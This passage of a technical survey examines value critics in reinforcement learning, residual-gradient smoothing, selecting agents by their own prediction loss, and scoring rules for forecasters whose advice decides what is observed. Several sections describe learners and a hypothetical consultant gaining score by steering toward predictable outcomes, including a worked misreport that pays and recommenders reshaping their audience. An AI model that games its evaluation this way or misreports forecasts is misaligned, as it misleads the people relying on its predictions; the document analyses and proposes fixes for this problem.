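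*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) reduced interference by alternating between two phases of training. The first phase trains the policy, and the second trains the policy network to predict values as well, with a penalty for changing its action probabilities. The method learned faster than ordinary PPO in nearly every Procgen game. It worked almost as well with a single shared network, as long as the value gradient did not reach the shared layers in the first phase.

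Cobbe and colleagues found that more passes over the data in the second phase generally helped, up to about six, but running the phase too often hurt. Value prediction therefore built features that were useful to the policy, as long as the penalty kept the policy from changing much. This fits the interference explanation well. But the penalty would also have limited any drift toward low-variance policies, and neither Cobbe and colleagues nor Aitchison and Sweetser measured how variable their agents' rewards were.

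The failure was more severe in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2025), where the actor's and critic's gradients both updated a shared transformer. Performance collapsed, and on one simulated running task the gradients grew to extreme values. Training was stable with separate transformers, or with a shared one that the critic's gradient did not update. The paper attributes the failure to conflicting objectives, since the actor maximises reward while the critic minimises TD error. But in the standard versions of these robot simulations, the state and action determine the reward, so the critic's gradient could not have favoured behaviour with less noisy rewards. An agent that had shifted towards predictable behaviour should also have had small errors and gradients.

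Designers now often prevent the value loss from updating the policy's parameters. In *ADAPT* (2026), a navigation system, the actor and critic share a large network, but the value loss updates only the critic's own output layers. *T1* (2026), which trains a language model to work in a computer terminal, uses a separate critic as large as the model.

### Critics in language-model training

When the policy is a language model, a critic has less influence over its own test data, because the training set fixes the prompts and the model can change only how variable its rewards are on each one. Many of these rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$ and zero when the model always fails or always succeeds. Even a training rule that reduced this variance would therefore improve the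 model on any prompt that it already solves more than half the time.

The critics in these systems are also far from the perfect fit that Vivanti's argument assumes. Wang and colleagues stopped responses at fixed points and sampled many continuations from each to estimate the true chance of success. They then compared how that chance changed between points with the change the critic predicted. A standard PPO critic did no better than chance at predicting the direction of the change, getting it right 50 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 46 per cent at the last.

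Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that critics' predictions stay fairly flat within a response even where the true chance of success changes sharply. They trace this partly to an "implicit variance penalty" in the squared loss. When every position in a response has the same final reward as its target, the loss equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions around that average. This penalty applies to differences between the critic's own predictions, whether or not the policy's rewards are noisy. Because the penalty comes from rearranging the ordinary squared error, the true values still minimise the loss with enough data. When Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated positions per response, its error fell by between 11 and 36 per cent at the points they checked.

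A critic can harm training if its data give it the wrong mean. Zhou and colleagues tested discarding responses that hit the length limit. When they discarded these from both the actor's and the critic's training data, the critic learned the average reward of completed responses only. Reward among completed responses rose, but the share of responses cut off at the limit approached 100 per cent and overall reward stayed low. Keeping those responses in the critic's data gave higher overall reward, although training was still not fully stable. The harm came from leaving out bad outcomes and would have occurred with any amount of reward noise.

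One run in the same experiments looks like Vivanti's consultant. Zhou and colleagues tracked explained variance, the fraction of the variation in returns that the critic's predictions account for. In HL-Gauss PPO, one of the methods they compared, it approached 1 only after the actor's performance had collapsed, so the near-perfect predictions are more likely a result of the collapse than its cause. That critic also trains on a classification loss instead of a squared error, and the comparison used a single run per method. In Zhou and colleagues' own method, explained variance and reward rose together.

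Explained variance is still a better diagnostic for the critic than the raw loss. The squared loss falls when a policy's returns become steadier, even if the critic has learned nothing. Explained variance accounts for this by comparing the error with the variation that remains in the returns. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts training. A negative value means that subtracting the critic's predictions adds noise to the actor's updates.

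## Training rules that do minimise the variance of the error

The variance term does not affect semi-gradient updates on average, but these updates do not follow the gradient of any single loss, and training can diverge. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of learning from recorded data, cites a 1996 example showing that a method that repeatedly refits its estimates to fixed targets can diverge even with unlimited data and a one-weight model that can represent the correct values exactly.

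Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, proposed updates that follow a true gradient. They differentiate through both of the estimates in the TD error:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\big(\nabla_w V_w(S_t) - \gamma\,\nabla_w V_w(S_{t+1})\big)$$

Suppose the target is higher than the estimate for the current state. A semi-gradient update raises that estimate. A residual-gradient update also lowers the estimate for the next state, which lowers the target, so the target and the current state's estimate move toward each other.

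With one sampled next state per update, this rule performs gradient descent on the whole expected squared TD error, including the part of the target's variance that comes from the next state's value, $\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(V(S_{t+1}))$. The network can reduce this part by giving similar values to the possible next states. Training then lowers the variance of the error, as Vivanti's argument requires, but it may not make the agent prefer lower-variance actions.

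### The A-split example

A standard textbook example, the A-split, isolates the effect. Every episode starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability. The episode then ends, with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. The move out of A gives no reward and there is no discounting, so the correct values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The agent keeps a separate table entry for each state, so it could store these values exactly.

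| Estimates for A, B, C | Squared error leaving A | Squared error leaving B or C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1, 0 (correct) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1/2, 3/4, 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

Single-sample residual-gradient training ends up at the wrong estimates because they have half the loss of the correct ones. The estimate for B appears in two errors, one against A's estimate of 1/2 and one against the reward of 1. The sum of their squares is smallest when B's estimate is 3/4, halfway between the two. Semi-gradient training moves B's estimate only toward B's own reward, so the estimate reaches the correct value of 1.

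The distortion grows with delay. If each branch passes through nine states before the episode ends, the loss is lowest when the estimates move from 1/2 in ten equal steps, up to 1 on the winning branch and down to 0 on the losing one. Right after the split, the outcome is already certain, but the estimates are 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 1 and 0.

### Shrunken estimates and steady actions

Smaller differences between outcomes do not alone make an agent avoid gambles. Suppose the agent in A can choose between the random move and a sure reward of 0.4. The errors at B and C cancel, so the estimate for the random move is still 1/2 and the agent correctly takes the gamble.

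These errors can lead to bad choices in other states. Suppose an action in another state always leads to B, but almost all the data on B come from episodes that started in A. The agent then values the action at about 3/4 and would choose a sure reward of 0.8 over it, even though the action always yields 1. It would also choose an action that always leads to C, valued at about 1/4, over a sure reward of 0.2. Both choices lose reward, although none of the options has any variance.

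The estimate for A itself can also be wrong if the two outcomes take different numbers of steps. Adding two unrewarded states after C raises A's estimate to 2/3, while adding them after B instead lowers it to 1/3. A longer branch spreads the gap between A's estimate and the final outcome over more steps, which makes the sum of squares smaller, so A's estimate ends up closer to the outcome that arrives sooner. The gamble is worth 0.5, but the agent would choose it over a sure 0.6 if the loss took longer to arrive, and would choose a sure 0.4 over it if the win took longer.

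In the slow-win version, the agent rejects a better but noisier option, as Vivanti predicted. However, the returns have the same variance in both versions, so although randomness makes the error possible, the timing of the outcomes determines its direction.

### Reward noise without next-state noise

The two-armed bandit has no next state, so residual-gradient and semi-gradient updates are identical there. In Vivanti's endless version there is a next state, but it is always the same one. If $q$ is the estimate for the right arm, its expected squared error is

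$$(1 + 0.95q - q)^2 + 6.25 = (1 - 0.05q)^2 + 6.25$$

This is lowest at the correct value, $q = 20$. The noise adds 6.25 for every $q$, so it doesn't change the estimate, even under a training rule that differentiates through the target. Pure reward noise acts like noisy labels in supervised learning, which raise the loss of every predictor by the same amount. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* explains, reinforcement learning differs because part of the noise in its targets depends on the function it is fitting.

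Reward noise affects the learned values if the reward can be inferred from the next state. Suppose a coin toss either pays 1 and leads to B or pays −1 and leads to C, and neither state pays anything afterwards. All the correct values are 0. Without discounting, the squared TD loss is lowest with −1/2 for B and 1/2 for C, because these incorrect values halve the error on the coin toss. They result from the covariance between the reward and the next state's value, which is part of the target's variance. The estimate for the starting state remains correct.

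### Two independent next states

To avoid these distortions, training should minimise the squared Bellman error instead of the squared TD error. A second next state, drawn independently from the same state and action, makes this possible because the product of the two TD errors has the right average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^{(1)}\delta^{(2)} \mid s,a\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid s,a]\big)^2$$

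With the correct values, the TD error on leaving A is either 1/2 or −1/2, so its square is always 1/4. The product of two independent errors is 1/4 half the time and −1/4 the other half, so it averages zero, as it should.

Baird proposed this double sampling, but it requires a simulator that can return to the same state and draw another next state. An agent in the real world sees only one next state per visit. Deterministic environments don't require a second sample because, as *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) points out, repeated samples are identical.

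Even double sampling fails if the network cannot tell two states apart. In a variant of the example, A is replaced by two starting states that look identical to the network, one always leading to B and the other always to C. The network cannot predict which comes next, but a simulator that returns to the same starting state gets the same next state every time. The two samples therefore agree, the product of their errors is just the squared error, and training again gives B and C estimates of 3/4 and 1/4.

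Another approach is to combine errors before squaring them. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) computes one error for a language model's whole response instead of one per step. In the A-split, the two TD errors of an episode add up to the final reward minus the estimate for A. The estimate for B or C cancels, so the loss no longer pulls that estimate toward A's. The problem is often absent in text generation because, once the model has chosen a token, the next state is the old text plus that token. The next state's value then has no variance unless a tool or a user adds something unpredictable.

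### Continuous time and quadratic variation

The smoothing becomes extreme when the learner observes a randomly moving state at very short intervals. Jia and Zhou (2022), in *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space*, analysed this case for a fixed policy. They tracked the rewards collected so far plus the current value estimate:

$$M_t = \int_0^t r_s\,ds + V(t, X_t)$$

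Without discounting, each TD error is the change in $M$ over one interval. If the value function is correct, $M$ is a martingale, a random process whose expected future level, given everything so far, equals its present level. A gambler's fortune in a fair game is an example, as it fluctuates with no predictable trend.

The quadratic variation of a process over a period is the limit of the sum of its squared changes as the intervals between measurements shrink. It is zero for a smooth curve and positive for a process that fluctuates randomly at every scale. Jia and Zhou proved that as the intervals shrink, the estimates that minimise the mean-square TD error approach those that minimise the expected quadratic variation of $M$. Minimising quadratic variation is the wrong goal because a correct $M$ has no trend but can fluctuate a great deal.

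Their simplest example uses Brownian motion, a continuous random walk with no trend. It starts at 0 and runs for one unit of time, and the payoff is its final position. The correct value at position $x$ is therefore $x$. Jia and Zhou used estimates of the form $(1 + \theta(1-t))\,x$, which are correct when $\theta = 0$. The quadratic variation is

$$\int_0^1 \big(1+\theta(1-t)\big)^2\,dt = \tfrac{1}{3}\theta^2 + \theta + 1$$

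This equals 1 at the correct $\theta$ and falls to its minimum of 1/4 at $\theta = -3/2$. In simulations with intervals of 0.01, gradient descent on the mean-square TD error settled at $-3/2$, whether it updated after each episode or after every step. Near the start of an episode, the learned value of position $x$ is about $-x/2$, which has the wrong sign. A continuous-time version of the ordinary semi-gradient update found the correct $\theta = 0$.

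Jia and Zhou connect the result to an earlier remark by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto that penalising all TD errors achieves "something more like temporal smoothing than accurate prediction". Kobeissi and Bach found that, in an endless task with discounting, gradient descent on the squared error can converge only to a constant value function in the limit of short intervals. An agent that relied on such a function would choose the action with the highest immediate expected reward, so it would be short-sighted but would not particularly favour steady rewards.

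For recorded episodes, Jia and Zhou propose comparing each estimate with the rewards that actually followed, which amounts to training on full returns. They proved that this minimises the average squared distance from the correct values. The variance of full returns does not depend on the network's weights, so the high minimum loss does not mean that training distorts the estimates.

The distortion can also be modest in practice. In a robot task in *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026), the critic's squared error fell by several orders of magnitude and then stayed near a small nonzero level, which the paper attributes partly to the variance term. Independent simulations showed that the critic had still learned where the high-value region lay and how it shifted with the robot's orientation, although some values were inaccurate.

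### Subtracting the variance with a second function

In 2008 András Antos, Csaba Szepesvári and Rémi Munos published a correction that works with one next state per visit. It trains an auxiliary function $g$ to predict the target $Y$ from the state and action. The best possible prediction is the mean target, and the squared error that remains is exactly the target's variance. Subtracting it leaves the squared Bellman error:

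$$\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s,a] - Q(s,a)\big)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - Q(s,a))^2 \mid s,a\big] - \min_g\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - g(s,a))^2 \mid s,a\big]$$

In the A-split, the correct values have a squared error of 1/4 on leaving A. All of it is variance, so their corrected loss is 0. The shrunken values have a squared error of 1/16 on leaving A, which is also variance, so the correction removes it. Their squared error of 1/16 on leaving B or C remains, because the rewards there are certain and $g$ can predict them perfectly. The shrunken values therefore have an average corrected loss of 1/32, so the correct values now have the lower loss.

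SBEED, an algorithm that Bo Dai and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a related form in which $g$ estimates the mean TD error:

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid s,a]\big)^2 = \max_g\,\mathbb{E}\big[2\,g(s,a)\,\delta - g(s,a)^2 \mid s,a\big]$$

The TD error on the right is not squared, so a single next state gives an unbiased estimate for any given $g$.

Both corrections depend on how well $g$ fits. In the 2008 version, if $g$ is too simple to represent the mean target, its error exceeds the true variance and training subtracts too much. The loss then favours value estimates that make the target hard for $g$ to predict, which is the opposite of smoothing. If $g$ is so flexible that it memorises each recorded outcome, its error is zero and training subtracts nothing, which brings back the original squared TD loss. Training is also computationally difficult because it has to minimise over one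 function while maximising over another. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* notes that this can be solved exactly for linear functions but is less clearly tractable for neural networks.

### Offline learning

Such corrections are useful in offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of records and cannot revisit a state. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) applies one to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's recorded decisions. A standard test case is a maintenance manager who decides in each period whether to replace a bus engine. The method requires a known reward for one action in each state, such as replacing the engine.

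Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the algorithm, called GLADIUS, which alternates between two steps. One step trains an auxiliary function $\zeta$ to predict the next state's value. The other adjusts the action values so that the recorded decisions become more likely and, for the actions with known rewards, the corrected loss falls:

$$\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2 - \gamma^2\big(V(s') - \zeta(s,a)\big)^2$$

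Rewards are deterministic in this setting, so the correction needs only the next state's value. After training, the same auxiliary function recovers the unknown rewards through $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$. Shrunken next-state values would distort those rewards. In simulations of the bus problem, including a version with a very large state space, Kang and colleagues found that their method matched or outperformed existing ones.

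*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) multiplies TD errors by weighting functions and averages the results, instead of squaring each error. For correct values, every such average is zero however noisy the transitions are. In the A-split, a weighting function that is 1 at B and 0 elsewhere gives a nonzero average for the shrunken estimate, because the TD error on leaving B is always 1/4.

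## Selecting agents by their prediction loss

Ordinary training steps do not account for how the value estimates affect the agent's own behaviour, but comparing whole agents by their loss includes that effect. Suppose one agent always pulls left and another always pulls right, both with correct estimates. Their losses are 0 and 6.25 respectively. A designer who keeps the agent with the lower loss will choose the one that earns 0 per pull over the one that earns 1, even though no update moved an estimate in the wrong direction.

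This can also happen within a single run. Designers often save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training and keep the best one. The agent that began with estimates of 0 and −1 had a loss of 0.51 while it preferred the left arm and 5.94 once it had learned to prefer the right. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would restore a network saved before the agent found the better arm.

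Choosing hyperparameters, the settings a designer fixes before training, by their loss raises the same problem. When an agent wrongly prefers the left arm, exploring less lowers its loss because it pulls the noisy arm less often. Tuning the exploration rate to minimise loss would therefore remove the random pulls that could correct the mistake.

### Population-based training

Population-based training automates this kind of selection. It trains a group of agents in parallel and scores each one's fitness at a fixed interval of training steps. In a common version, the program then replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including the weights and hyperparameters, and makes small random changes to the hyperparameters. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) explains that the method suits reinforcement learning because the data change as agents learn, so the best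 hyperparameters change too. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a language model, with eight learners that each train for 66 hours on four GPUs.

If the fitness score is the agent's own prediction loss, a low-variance policy spreads quickly. Suppose one of ten agents prefers the left arm. In the first round, copies of that agent and of one right-arm agent replace the two agents with the highest losses, so two agents now prefer the left arm. Each later round adds two more, and after five rounds all ten prefer it.

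Ordinary learning works against this, but it can be too slow. With a step size of 0.1 and 10 per cent random pulls, an agent whose estimate for the right arm is −1 needs about 140 pulls before that estimate passes 0 on average. If selection happens every 20 pulls, agents that avoid the right arm take over the whole group in 100 pulls. After that, an agent that discovers the right arm has the highest loss in the group, so the next round of selection overwrites it. If the fitness score were total reward instead, the right-arm agents would usually win.

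### Incentives that selection reveals

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this effect of selection on algorithms that influence their own data. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict.

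They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. They call it revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would acquire that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. In the two-armed task, an incentive to pull left is present whenever the score is the squared error on the agent's own pulls. It stays hidden under ordinary updates but is revealed when agents are selected by their loss. Vivanti showed that the incentive is present and concluded that agents would follow it.

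The supervised test in the paper isolates the difference. The learner receives no inputs and predicts two random numbers at every step:

$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s_t\,\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1)$$

The hidden state $s_t$ is 0 if the learner's previous prediction for $y_2$ was above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The intended solution is to predict 0 for both numbers. With $\sigma = 1$, that gives a total expected squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for $y_2$ adds 0.25 to the error on $y_2$ but removes all the variance from the next $y_1$, so the total falls to about 1.25.

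Plain gradient descent learned the intended predictions, because a higher prediction for $y_2$ only increases the error on the current step. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tuned the learning rate and measured fitness by the loss on the last step of each interval. The gradient updates were the same as before, but large populations often learned to raise the prediction for $y_2$. Failures were more frequent with short intervals, which allow more rounds of selection, and with large populations, which are more likely to contain an outlier that already benefits from raising this prediction.

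The failures occurred even with an interval of one step, when later losses don't affect selection. A learner that predicts above 0.5 now probably did so on the previous step too, so its current loss already includes the benefit.

The second test uses rewards instead of prediction errors. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next, so constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −1/2. The discount factor is 0, so the agent should ignore the next reward and defect. Agents trained with a standard policy-gradient method did defect. With population-based training in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000, agents often cooperated when the population was large and the interval short. A different outer loop, which adjusted the agents to maximise total reward over the interval, also produced cooperation,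 but only for intervals longer than one step.

Q-learning also failed even without selection, cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Krueger and colleagues had to start these agents with one artificial memory of a bad reward for defecting; otherwise the agents always learned to defect. The agents cooperated because their actions were correlated with the hidden state. An agent that switches to defection earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 repeatedly, so its average for defection soon falls back to the average for cooperation. The two-armed bandit has no hidden state that carries over from one pull to the next, so an agent cannot come to prefer the left arm in this way.

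### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that makes the next target easier to predict then helps whichever learner moves into its copy, and gains no advantage in the ranking.

This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of plain training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It also prevented mostly cooperative behaviour in all the Q-learning runs.

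Context swapping would not help in the two-armed bandit. It removes benefits that arrive on a later step, whereas pulling left makes the reward predictable on the same step. An agent that pulls left has no error in any copy of the bandit, so selection by loss would still favour it.

It also failed in a simulation of the news recommender, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user type an article increased its interest in similar articles, and user types that liked what they saw became more likely to return. Twenty recommenders, each a small neural network, learned to predict clicks. Every ten steps, copies of the most accurate replaced the least accurate, with no tuning of hyperparameters. Over 20 trials, this selection made accuracy rise faster, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster, and interests drifted further overall. After a few hundred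 steps, the audience usually consisted of a single user type.

A recommender might change its audience more just because it predicts better, so Krueger and colleagues compared the amount of change at equal levels of accuracy. Selection increased the change above 60 per cent accuracy and reduced it below that. The result also depended on the audience changing faster than individual interests. Context swapping had no significant effect on the change, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuitable here because the audiences diverge, so the best predictions for one are wrong for another.

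None of these experiments selected agents by the TD error of a value network. They show that selection can reveal an incentive that gradient steps don't, and the calculation for the two arms shows that selecting by TD error would favour the lower-variance policy.

### Comparing candidates on shared data

One fix is to score every candidate on the same data, so that none can lower its loss by collecting easier data. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* to choose between ways of preventing overfitting. They warn that if agents are trained separately, their TD errors are not comparable. TD error usually grows as an agent finds higher rewards, so the agent with the lowest error may be the one that has learned least. This problem comes from the size of the rewards and would exist even without randomness.

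The agents train on a shared store of transitions. At most steps, the agent with the lowest TD error on held-out transitions chooses the action. Across 13 simulated control tasks, this method had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, compared with 3.60 for the best fixed choice of agent, although it settled on a poor agent in one task. On a swimming task, selecting agents by training error instead of held-out error favored the one with no protection against overfitting.

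*Adaptive $q$-Network* (Vincent et al., 2025) also selects networks by error during training. It trains several value networks with different hyperparameters and uses the one with the smallest approximation error to compute a shared target for all of them. On the same transitions, noise in the shared target raises every network's expected error equally, so it does not favour any of them. Vincent et al. report better performance on robot simulations and Atari games, and greater robustness to randomness.

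If each network computes its own target, comparing candidates on the same data removes only part of the problem, because the variance of the next state's estimated value still differs between candidates. In the A-split, selecting by squared TD error would favor the shrunken estimates over the correct ones, even though both candidates use the same episodes. For this reason, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, call squared TD error "generally unsuitable" for comparing candidates when transitions are random.

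Such comparisons are common in offline model selection, where a designer has to choose a policy from recorded data without trying any of the candidates. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi et al., 2023) measured the effect of noise in a task with four states and 30 candidates. Selection by squared TD error quickly got worse as the transitions became more random, while the paper's own method stayed stable. That method trains a regression for each candidate to predict the average target, much like the auxiliary function in the 2008 correction, and compares the candidate's estimates with that prediction.

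They found the same pattern in two larger tasks. Squared TD error worked well for balancing a bicycle, a task with little noise, and much worse for a noisy mobile-health problem, while the regression method worked on both. These tasks also differ in the amount of data and the frequency of rewards, so the four-state experiment is better evidence that noise is the cause. On four Atari games, they scored each method's top five policies on a scale from 0 for the worst possible choice to 100 for the best. The regression method averaged between 65 and 95, and squared TD error between 47 and 87.

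The correction takes a lot of compute, almost a week on six GPUs for each Atari dataset. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had also objected that it requires choosing a regression model, which creates another selection problem. Zitovsky and colleagues choose the model with the lowest squared error on held-out data, which is a fair comparison because the regressions for one candidate all predict the same targets.

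Van der Laan and colleagues avoid the regression by averaging weighted TD errors instead of squaring them. The weights are the differences between one candidate's estimates and another's. In the A-split, this average is 0 for the correct estimates and 1/32 for the shrunken ones. With more candidates, the method repeats the comparison for every pair, subtracts a penalty that depends on how much the two differ, and picks the candidate whose worst score is lowest.

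### Inaccurate values without noise

A value estimator can have a low TD error and still be inaccurate, even when nothing is random. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots with deterministic movements and policies, so the loss floor was zero and the TD error equalled the Bellman error. It compared residual-gradient training with fitted Q evaluation, which repeatedly fits a network to fixed targets. On the noisiest dataset for a humanoid robot, residual-gradient training had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its values were wrong by 63 per cent of the average true value. The corresponding figures for fitted Q evaluation were 484 and 10 per cent.

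Bellman error can be low even when the value estimates are wrong. One reason is that errors in neighbouring states cancel. With a discount factor of 0.99, estimates that are all too high by 100 have a Bellman error of only 1. Another reason is missing data. If the records contain a move to a state but nothing that happens afterwards, the network can give both states wrong values that are consistent with each other and have no error on the recorded move.

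*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) accepts these criticisms but attributes many of the poor results to missing data, which would make the task hard for any method. The choice of candidates can also cause poor results. When Zitovsky and colleagues considered only candidates with high Bellman errors in the four-state task, the one with the lowest error had a return of 0.185, while the best had 0.953. They used the true Bellman error, which excludes the noise. A weak relationship between TD error and policy quality is therefore not evidence for Vivanti's mechanism unless the experiment also varies the noise.

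### Reading a falling value loss

During a training run, the policy, the data and the value network all change together, so a falling value loss has several possible explanations. Suppose a language model has a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem, receives a reward of 1 for each success, and has a critic that predicts its chance of success exactly. The loss is 0.25. If the critic stays exact, the loss falls to 0.0475 whether the model gets worse and solves 5 per cent of each kind of problem or improves and solves 95 per cent. A rising loss is equally ambiguous, as when the two-armed agent discovers the right arm.

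The usual alternative to the raw loss is explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(G - V(S)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

An explained variance of 0 means the critic predicts no better than a constant. Several recent results connect this measure to performance. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains language models to use tools, explained variance on held-out data rose from 0.52 to 0.79 for the larger model. In both the larger and smaller models, the method overtook its PPO baseline at about the step where explained variance passed 0.60. *Le Critique* (2026) gives the critic privileged information and finds that reward improves most where explained variance improves most.

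However, *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the same pattern as the HL-Gauss PPO run. In another version of PPO, explained variance was above 0.95 late in each run, after the reward had collapsed. High explained variance means that the critic predicts the current policy's returns well, whether those returns are high or low. Selecting agents by explained variance could therefore also favour policies whose outcomes are easy to predict.

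Even a good critic can have low explained variance. The variance of returns is the sum of the variance of the states' true values and the average variance that remains within each state. Zhou and colleagues apply this decomposition to language-model critics. A perfect critic explains only the first part. If half the problems have a 90 per cent chance of success and half have 10 per cent, the highest possible explained variance is 0.64. If every problem has a 50 per cent chance, it is 0. Explained variance also ignores constant errors, so adding 10 to all of a critic's predictions does not change its score.

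Comparing the loss with an estimate of its floor addresses these problems. For a critic that trains on full returns, the designer can choose a sample of states, run several independent continuations from each, and measure the variance of their returns. Subtracting this variance from the critic's expected squared error leaves the squared error of its values. In the language-model example, the difference is zero before and after the change, so the fall in loss comes entirely from the policy. Li, Yan and colleagues estimated true values from such continuations. Like double sampling, the method requires an environment that can return to the same state. The continuations must also follow the current policy, because an estimate from an earlier policy gives the wrong floor.

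## An adviser paid for accuracy on the choices it causes

The consultant in Vivanti's allegory has a good reason to lie, whereas an ordinary training step does not push a value network toward false estimates. Economists and computer scientists have studied the consultant's position as a separate problem. An expert forecasts the outcome of each available action, the client takes the action with the best forecast, and the expert's pay depends only on how accurate the forecast for that action was.

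### What proper scoring rules guarantee

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's pay based on the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. *Elicitation for Aggregation* (2014) calls a rule strictly proper when only the honest report maximises the expected score, and notes that such rules exist for means as well as probabilities. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because a careless forecast earns as much as an honest one.

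To elicit a mean, the client can deduct the squared error from a fixed fee. By the same decomposition that gave the loss floor, a forecast of $r$ for an outcome with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ has an expected squared error of

$$(r - m)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Only the first term depends on the forecast, so the honest forecast is the best one.

The argument assumes that $m$ and $\sigma^2$ stay the same whatever the expert reports. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a study of paid advice from language models, calls this condition action-neutrality. The condition fails when the client always follows the advice and observes only the chosen action's outcome. The expert can then lower the second term by steering the client to an action whose outcome varies less.

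### A misreport that pays

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, and action B gives a reward of 3 or 0 with equal chance. B's mean reward is 1.5 and its variance is 2.25.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Client takes | Expected squared error | Client's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | B | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | A | 0 | 1 |
| 1.6 | 1.5 | A | 0.36 | 1 |

In the first row, the expert is honest. In the second, the expert puts B's mean below 1, so the client takes A, and the forecast for A is correct. The false forecast for B doesn't reduce the expert's pay because the client never tries B. In the third row, the expert exaggerates A instead. The expert still earns more than by being honest, but this lie leaves evidence, since the client expected 1.6 and received 1.

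Scoring rules other than squared error can have the same problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example in which a client uses an expert's forecasts to choose between two actions, one with a 0.5 probability of success and the other with 0.25. The expert's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If both forecasts are honest, the client takes the first action and the expert's expected score is −0.69. If the expert instead claims that the first action succeeds only 20 per cent of the time and forecasts the second honestly, the client takes the second and the expected score rises to −0.56.

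The expert favours predictable actions rather than bad ones, so the client loses only when the better action is also harder to predict. If the first action succeeded 90 per cent of the time, honest forecasts would have an expected score of −0.33 and the expert would no longer gain by lying.

### Always taking the best-looking action

The example comes from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. They analysed a client who always takes the action with the highest forecast probability of success. With such a client, no scoring rule can make honesty about every action strictly best for the expert, because the expert loses nothing by misreporting an action that the client won't take. A weaker goal, quasi-strict properness, requires that lying never raises the expert's expected score, and that any false forecast for the action the client ends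 up taking lowers it.

A symmetric scoring rule pays as much for a correctly forecast failure as for a correctly forecast success, so it cannot ensure that the adviser favors the action most likely to succeed. Othman and Sandholm found an asymmetric rule that can. If the forecast probability of success is $p$, it pays $2p - p^2$ after a success and $-p^2$ after a failure. An honest forecast then has an expected score of $p^2$, which is higher for the action more likely to succeed.

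Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, extended the rule to any number of outcomes. If the expert forecasts an expected payoff of $U$ and the client receives $u$, the score is

$$2Uu - U^2 = -(U-u)^2 + u^2$$

This rule fixes the worked example. Honest forecasts lead the client to choose B and give an expected score of $1.5^2 = 2.25$, while forecasting less than 1 for B leads the client to choose A and gives a score of 1. The rule differs from the squared-error deduction only by the term $u^2$, which the forecast cannot affect once the client has acted. But the average of $u^2$ is 4.5 for B and 1 for A, so adding it changes which action the expert prefers. The rule also requires that expected payoffs are never negative. Otherwise, a certain loss of 2 would earn the expert more than B. A client who might lose money can meet this requirement by first adding a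 constant to every payoff.

### Paying with shares

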